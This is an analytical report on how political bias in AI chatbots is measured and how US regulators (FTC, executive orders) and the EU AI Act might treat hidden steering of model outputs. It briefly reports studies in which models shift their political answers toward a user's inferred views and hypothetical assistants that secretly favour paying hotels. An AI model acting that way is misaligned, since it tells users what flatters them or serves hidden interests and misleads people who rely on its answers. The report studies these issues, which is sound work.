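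A *Washington Post* analysis rated the answers' content instead. *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Hindi, 2026) reports that ChatGPT most often presented left-leaning arguments, while Gemini presented both left- and right-leaning ones. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias?* criticizes the method and favors testing whether a model follows evidence and logic equally well in both directions. Average slant hides a lot, since a model that gave far-left answers on half the topics and far-right answers on the rest would score exactly in the middle.

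### False balance

Treating two sides alike can mislead people when one side is wrong. Rozado and Tetlock give flat-Earthism as an example of a conflict between neutrality and truth-seeking. US federal rules for government AI require both neutrality and truth-seeking. Anthropic's grader compares the strength of the evidence in each answer, so a model can lose points for honestly finding more evidence for one side. *When Roles Fail* (2026) found that models assigned to argue a position sometimes abandoned it when fact-checking contradicted it. If models do this more often with one party's claims, a paired test will show bias even though the facts may be the cause.

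The best reply is that fairness requires equal standards, which need not lead to equal conclusions. A model can firmly reject the claim that the Earth is flat and still pass a turnabout test, provided it would also reject an equally bad claim from the other side. Developers can also limit when they require balance. Anthropic, for example, wants Claude to represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus, and to stay factually accurate on every topic.

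Someone still has to decide which questions are settled, and people disagree about that too. In *Political Neutrality in AI is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) accept that true neutrality is neither feasible nor always desirable, but argue that developers should approximate it. An auditor applying this would publish the list of topics treated as open and score only the settled ones for accuracy.

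### Graders with their own slant

An AI grader may share the slant it is supposed to detect. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) had 26 models label political bias in news, and their performance was uneven across the political spectrum.

Anthropic points out that graders mostly agree. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 gave the same verdict on even-handedness for 92% of the pairs they both graded, while human raters in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. But much of this agreement could be chance, since two graders that each pass 90% of pairs and choose their failures at random will still agree 82% of the time. Measuring agreement also won't detect a slant that both graders share.

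Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that some of the disagreements arose because GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. These disagreements are about what even-handedness means, and clearer instructions could resolve them. *Poli-Bias* (2026), a test with 5,600 pairs about international conflicts, used stronger checks, including independent AI judges, masking and human raters who judged blind.

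### Questionnaires and the moving midpoint

Many studies have given models multiple-choice political quizzes and found that they lean left. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025) warns that the quizzes may themselves be miscalibrated and that their format doesn't resemble how people use chatbots.

The results also predict behaviour poorly. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 66 models a Swiss questionnaire of 75 policy questions and compared their answers with those of 184 members of parliament. The models agreed most with the left and least with the right. But when Barmettler put 48 real referendums to nine leading models, their votes were centrist and varied with the language of the question. Two models voted no on 83% to 94% of the proposals, at similar rates for progressive and conservative ones, which suggests caution about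 change rather than a party preference.

Answers also depend on who seems to be asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) confirmed the usual lean to the left in six models. When told the user was a conservative Republican, the models moved right eight times as far as they moved left for a progressive Democrat. The paper argues that models adapt to their audience and assume an unidentified questioner is on the left. Models that lean left also have less room to move further left, which could account for some of the difference. Either way, an auditor should vary the stated user before attributing a fixed ideology to a model.

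Any measure of distance from the centre also depends on where the centre is. *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* (Dolan, 2026) describes research in which models tended to share the outlook of the companies and countries that built them. Human raters don't solve this problem. Rozado and Tetlock, quoted by Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, expect even a representative group of raters to reproduce the norms of its own society and time.

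Paired prompts don't require a midpoint, but someone still has to choose the pairs. Anthropic's pairs mainly cover current American debates, and a Democratic and a Republican health policy don't represent the range of opinion in a country with six parties. An auditor therefore has to name the country, the date and the positions compared.

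## What would a regulator have to show?

Since 2025, the US government has tried to stop companies from slanting their models' outputs, first as a buyer of AI and then as a consumer protection regulator. It would have a harder job as a regulator, because it would have to prove that a company deceived people.

### From government purchasing to consumer protection

In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It applies only to language models that federal agencies buy, which must be truthful on factual questions and ideologically neutral. Neutrality here means developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Jung (2026), in *The FTC's AI Preemption Authority is Limited*, quotes the order's complaint about "social agendas" that "distort the quality and accuracy of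 the output". In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to write these principles into contracts and to ask sellers for documentation. A buyer can do this without proving that anyone was deceived, because the contract sets the standard.

Executive Order 14365, signed that same month, went beyond government purchases. In July 2025, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws (Moriarty, 2026, *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*). The order told the FTC to explain when the federal ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs of AI models". That phrase implies that the outputs were truthful before the state required any change, and critics reply that no unaltered model exists.

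The order's one example was Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI systems used for decisions such as hiring and lending. According to the order, this could make models "produce false results". Jung answers that Colorado wanted to stop models from repeating distortions in past decisions. The law could have had either effect. In the earlier college example, a law against unequal predictions might have prompted either the edit that matched the recorded pass rates or the one that overshot them.

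Colorado replaced the Act on May 14, 2026, before it took effect. Moriarty explains that the new version uses existing civil rights laws as its standard for bias. On July 1 the FTC published its proposed policy statement, almost four months late. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, reported that Colorado had already repealed the rules the proposal singled out. But the FTC is worried about liability for discrimination that results from how customers use a system, and Inside Privacy (2026), a law firm's blog, traces that liability to a section of the replacement law.

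The FTC took comments on its draft policy statement until July 31 and doesn't appear to have adopted a final version by early December 2026. Even a final version would not bind anyone. *CTRL + ALT + DECEIVE* (2026), an analysis by another law firm, Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, calls a policy statement the agency's least binding tool.

On August 7, the FTC announced a second policy, on disparate impact, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell. A practice has a disparate impact when it disadvantages a group, whether or not anyone intended that. In its *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims*, the commission says it will stop bringing disparate-impact cases "in any context". It will also bring no discrimination cases under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair and deceptive practices, but it will still pursue intentional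 discrimination in lending. Disparate impact remains part of employment law, according to American Banker's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

The commission argues that gaps between groups can have innocent causes and that holding companies liable for these gaps pushes them to balance results by race. The first point is sound, since groups with different base rates will get different results even from a perfect model. But some gaps arise because a model predicts the wrong thing, as when the hospital algorithm predicted costs instead of illness. If the FTC adopts the July proposal, a company could face a case for secretly narrowing a gap between groups, but generally not for leaving the gap in place.

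### The FTC's theory in five parts

The FTC would rely on the ordinary law of deception, which forbids misleading a reasonable consumer about something that matters to them. A deception claim about a model's outputs has five parts.

| What the FTC would need to establish | Main evidence | What testing the outputs can add |
|---|---|---|
| The company claimed, openly or by implication, that its system aims at accuracy | Advertisements and consumer surveys | Nothing |
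| The company deliberately steered the system towards something else | Internal documents and training records | When the outputs changed, and on which subjects |
| The outputs got worse | A comparison of two versions with a named target | Most of the proof |
| The difference matters to consumers | Surveys and experiments on what people choose | How many answers changed, and by how much |
| The company didn't adequately disclose it | The product's screens and tests of what users notice | Nothing |

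### What did the company promise?

The FTC contends that AI companies have told consumers their systems give the best outputs the technology allows. Its evidence includes slogans such as "Meet your thinking partner" and "Like an expert in your pocket". Bilal Sayyed, a former head of the FTC's policy planning office, replies in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement* (2026) that such slogans are puffery, too vague to be true or false. Under the FTC's own 1983 policy on deception, if an implied claim isn't clear from the advertisement itself, the commission needs evidence that consumers understand the advertisement to make that claim.

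The FTC also cites a finding that, more than 90% of the time, users accept AI answers without checking them. As Sayyed notes, this shows that people rely on the answers, but it doesn't show what they believe the developer trained the system to do. They might equally expect it to balance accuracy against safety, legality and tone.

A survey could measure the slogan's effect directly. Researchers could show 500 people a chatbot's advertisement and another 500 the same advertisement without the slogan, then ask both groups whether the company would ever put another aim ahead of accuracy. If 60% of the first group and 50% of the second say no, the slogan accounts for only ten percentage points. The other 50% already believed the company would always put accuracy first, or got that idea from the rest of the advertisement.

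That result would be a problem for the FTC, which argues that the nature of AI products also creates the expectation. Moriarty, who once advised an FTC chair, objects that a promise implied merely by offering a product is barely a promise. In an earlier case about tractors that could spray hot fuel, the commission refused to treat pure silence as deception because such a rule would have almost no limits.

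### Did the company do it on purpose?

The FTC exempts honest technical error, including hallucinations, which are false statements a model makes up because of its limitations. The agency would therefore have to show that someone chose to steer the outputs, but not why. Sayyed agrees that motive is irrelevant in deception law, so a company that alters answers to avoid bad publicity is in the same position as one that alters them for a political cause.

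Testing a model's outputs can't establish that its developer chose to distort them. Suppose a chatbot starts to understate a difference between two groups after an update. The developer may have trained it to understate the difference, trained it to be more polite without noticing the side effect, or added training text in which the difference is smaller. The answers could be identical in all three cases. Comparing the two versions' internals might show what the new training focused on, but the decision would appear in instructions to raters, design documents, or test results that managers saw before the release. The FTC can demand such records in an investigation.

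The FTC's proposal contains little evidence of this kind. Sayyed points out that the main factual support for the claim of secret ideological training is one news report about an employee's remarks. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner adds that all but one of the FTC's examples are hypothetical, and the real one is an ordinary false claim that software could replace human customer service staff.

Known side effects, such as the loss of factual accuracy that Huang and colleagues found after post-training, are harder to classify. A developer who knew of such a loss but released the model because users preferred it would have put another objective ahead of accuracy without wanting any wrong answers. The FTC accepts that systems balance accuracy against aims such as brevity and clarity, and that consumers often expect this, but it concedes in a footnote that the exact line may be difficult to draw.

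Twenty-one state attorneys general also see a problem with the exemption. In a letter on their behalf, the Massachusetts Attorney General (2026) warns that hallucinations may eventually become preventable, and that leaving them in would then be a design choice too.

### Did the outputs get worse?

Moriarty stresses that the FTC's theory covers companies' claims about their models rather than the models' outputs. In principle, the commission could win without presenting any false answers as evidence, by proving that a company promised one aim and pursued another. But it would struggle to explain how consumers lost anything if the outputs were as good as before.

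The clearest evidence would come from factual questions with published answers. A regulator with access to both versions should put the same questions to each. Suppose the old version answers 850 of 1,000 questions correctly and the new one 820, because 40 answers went from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right. If the update had no real effect on accuracy, each of the 50 changed answers would be equally likely to go either way, and the typical chance difference would be

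√(40 + 10) ≈ 7 answers

The actual difference is 30, more than four times as large. If the regulator had asked each version a different set of 1,000 questions, the same three-point drop would have been only 1.8 standard errors, too little to rule out chance. Using the same questions also gives the regulator 50 answers to read. If most of the 40 new errors deny real differences between men and women, that points towards the cause but doesn't prove intent.

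The debiasing instructions Wang and colleagues tested caused errors of this kind. A similar result from a commercial product would be good evidence of distortion.

A case involving a hiring tool would be much harder to prove. If the FTC measured the tool's accuracy against an employer's past decisions, the company could answer that those decisions were biased, and the records alone might not show who was right. The FTC has the burden of proof, so it would lose on this point if the evidence fitted both accounts equally well.

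Sayyed would restrict the theory to what can be verified, such as whether a system followed a stated constraint or consulted the sources it named. That would exclude advice about a marriage, persuasive essays and judgments on contested history. Tests of political slant can show unequal treatment in such answers, but they can't show that the answers became less accurate.

### Did it matter, and did the company disclose it?

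A claim is material if it is likely to affect what people buy or do. The FTC may presume that express claims are material, but Sayyed notes that its 1983 policy calls for "special caution" with some implied ones. Under the policy, the commission should also look closely before it acts on cheap products that people buy often and can easily judge. Many chatbots are cheap and people constantly compare them, but a user can't easily judge an answer about an unfamiliar disease.

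The size of the change matters here. Consumers might not care if an edit affects one answer in 10,000, unless those answers concern drug doses. Experiments can also show what people would choose. Hall and two coauthors found greater interest in more neutral models, which is some evidence that perceived slant affects people's choices.

According to the law firm Steptoe, a company could avoid liability by clearly and persistently notifying users that its system puts certain objectives ahead of what they expect. A line in the terms of service wouldn't be enough. The FTC gives little guidance on what would be, but a regulator could show people the actual screen and ask what they understood from it.

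The theory therefore doesn't forbid debiasing, or even an openly partisan chatbot. But to be safe, a company that thinks its edit made the answers more accurate would have to post a notice that it believes to be false.

### Is hidden steering ordinary deception?

The FDD, which supports the proposal, argues that the integrity of AI systems is a consumer protection issue because people rely on them for financial, legal and medical help. Suppose a travel assistant is advertised as finding the best hotel but secretly favours hotels that pay its developer. Most people would call that deceptive, even if the hotels are decent. Moriarty criticises the proposal but thinks its reasoning would cover hidden commercial interests like this. Sayyed agrees that people deserve to know when a system they use for important decisions pursues an aim materially different from the one they expect.

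The comparison with the travel assistant fails when an edit makes the system better at what the user wants. The Massachusetts Attorney General and the other signatories argue in their letter that responsible companies correct bias to make their products more accurate. They cite a genetic risk tool that works less well for non-white patients because its training data came mostly from one racial group. They also cite a company that paid $365,000 to settle a case over software that automatically rejected job applicants above a certain age. In *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, the National Consumer Law Center accuses the FTC of falsely claiming that any attempt to address bias makes a system less accurate.

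These examples show that debiasing doesn't always reduce accuracy. But the attorneys general overstate the case when they write that none of the changes companies make to comply with the law or prevent harm reduces accuracy. Requiring equal selection rates can reduce accuracy, as can debiasing instructions, so a regulator shouldn't presume that debiasing reduces accuracy or that it doesn't.

The attorneys general's stronger argument is that consumers already expect companies to adjust outputs to comply with anti-discrimination law. If so, a company that does this does not mislead them, even if its outputs become less accurate. A survey could test whether consumers expect this, but neither the attorneys general nor the FTC cites one.

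### Free speech

Sayyed objects that the FTC applies its principle selectively. Its examples of improper steering concern equity, historical injustices and "left-wing ideology", while a footnote exempts cybersecurity limits and refusals to produce content that the Constitution doesn't protect. Yet a safety refusal also steers users away from what they asked for without telling them. Sayyed would require disclosure of both kinds of steering or neither, unless there is evidence that consumers expect only one.

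This selectivity could cause trouble in court. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a private company's choices about which posts to show as expression, but left open how far this applies to AI. The government can require companies to disclose plain facts, but forcing a company to describe its design as ideological would probably go beyond that. Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026) compares the proposal to the FTC's 1978 attempt to limit television advertising of sugary food to children, after which Congress cut the agency's powers.

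Jung adds that Section 5 covers only deception in commerce. An advertisement hidden in an answer would qualify, but many answers are closer to a newspaper's reply to a reader's question. The free speech objection seems weakest when the FTC holds a company to a specific promise about its product, and is much stronger when officials would have to decide which account of a contested question is free of ideology.

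### Can the FTC override state law?

Federal law overrides a state law if a company can't obey both, or if the state law obstructs what Congress set out to do. The first ground looks hopeless here, because a company could make the change a state requires and disclose it. Moriarty notes that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, called the second ground "an incoherent doctrine" when he was Virginia's solicitor general.

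Jung argues that the FTC would need to issue a formal rule, which could take years and would require evidence that the deception is widespread. The attorneys general say that only Congress or the courts can decide the matter. In a footnote to its August statement on disparate impact, the FTC said that the statement doesn't override state or local laws.

To show that a state law forces companies to deceive people, the FTC would also have to establish that compliance makes outputs less accurate, not just different. If an equally accurate but less discriminatory model is available, the state law doesn't require any loss of accuracy.

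### Making companies prove specific claims

A more promising approach is for regulators to check the claims companies already make in their advertising. The FTC has long required advertisers to have a reasonable basis for factual claims about their products, a rule known as substantiation. In 2025 it acted against Workado, which sold software to detect AI-written text. The site Shadow AI Watch reports that the company advertised 98% accuracy, while independent tests found 74.5% on mixed content and 53.2% on non-academic text. That year the FTC also finalised an order against IntelliVision, which it had accused of claiming without adequate evidence that its facial recognition software was free of racial and gender bias.

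Substantiation avoids most of the difficulties above. The company chose the target when it made the claim, so the regulator doesn't have to define accuracy. The regulator doesn't have to prove intent either. Doubtful evidence also counts against the company, because a company that can't tell whether its claim is true doesn't have a reasonable basis for making it.

The tests can be cheap when a claim is badly wrong. A few dozen texts would be enough to distinguish 98% accuracy from 53%. Smaller exaggerations take more work. If a company advertises 95% and the truth is 90%, the rule of 2.8 standard errors gives

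n = 2.8² × (0.90 × 0.10) / 0.05² ≈ 282

test cases. These have to resemble the cases that customers will have. Workado had trained its model on academic abstracts, so a high score on academic writing would have said little about other text.

The same approach would work for a company that advertises less gender bias "with no loss of accuracy". It should be able to produce results for both versions on the same questions, broken down by subject and group, and name the source of the correct answers. It should also count refusals, so that withheld answers aren't mistaken for improvements, and state how large a loss its test could have missed. If 50 of 1,000 answers changed, half from right to wrong and half from wrong to right, the test could reliably detect only a net loss of about 20 answers or more (2.8 × √50). The company could then claim that it had found no loss of more than about two percentage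 points, but not that there was no loss.

Substantiation depends on companies making specific claims, so a cautious company could avoid it by removing the numbers from its advertising and keeping the slogans. Government buyers could still ask for the figures in their contracts, but ordinary consumers can't.

### The European approach

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 imposes duties on developers of systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring and credit scoring, whether or not the developers advertise anything. Under Article 10, they must examine training and test data for biases that could harm people's safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take suitable steps to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, and the instructions for use must state the accuracy figures and how the developers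 measured them.

The Act thus treats looking for bias and achieving accuracy as compatible duties for a developer. Under strict conditions, developers may use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, when they can't find and correct bias without it. This data would help an auditor who needs results for each group. In the United States, investigators often lack such data and must guess people's race from their surnames and addresses, a method that the FTC criticised in August for its errors.

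The Act doesn't specify what a developer should do when reducing a disparity lowers measured accuracy, since the word "appropriate" leaves room for judgment. It also covers ordinary chatbot answers less fully, because they mostly fall outside the high-risk category. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them. Once they apply, a regulator could establish a breach by showing that a developer never examined its data for bias, without proving that any output was biased or wrong.
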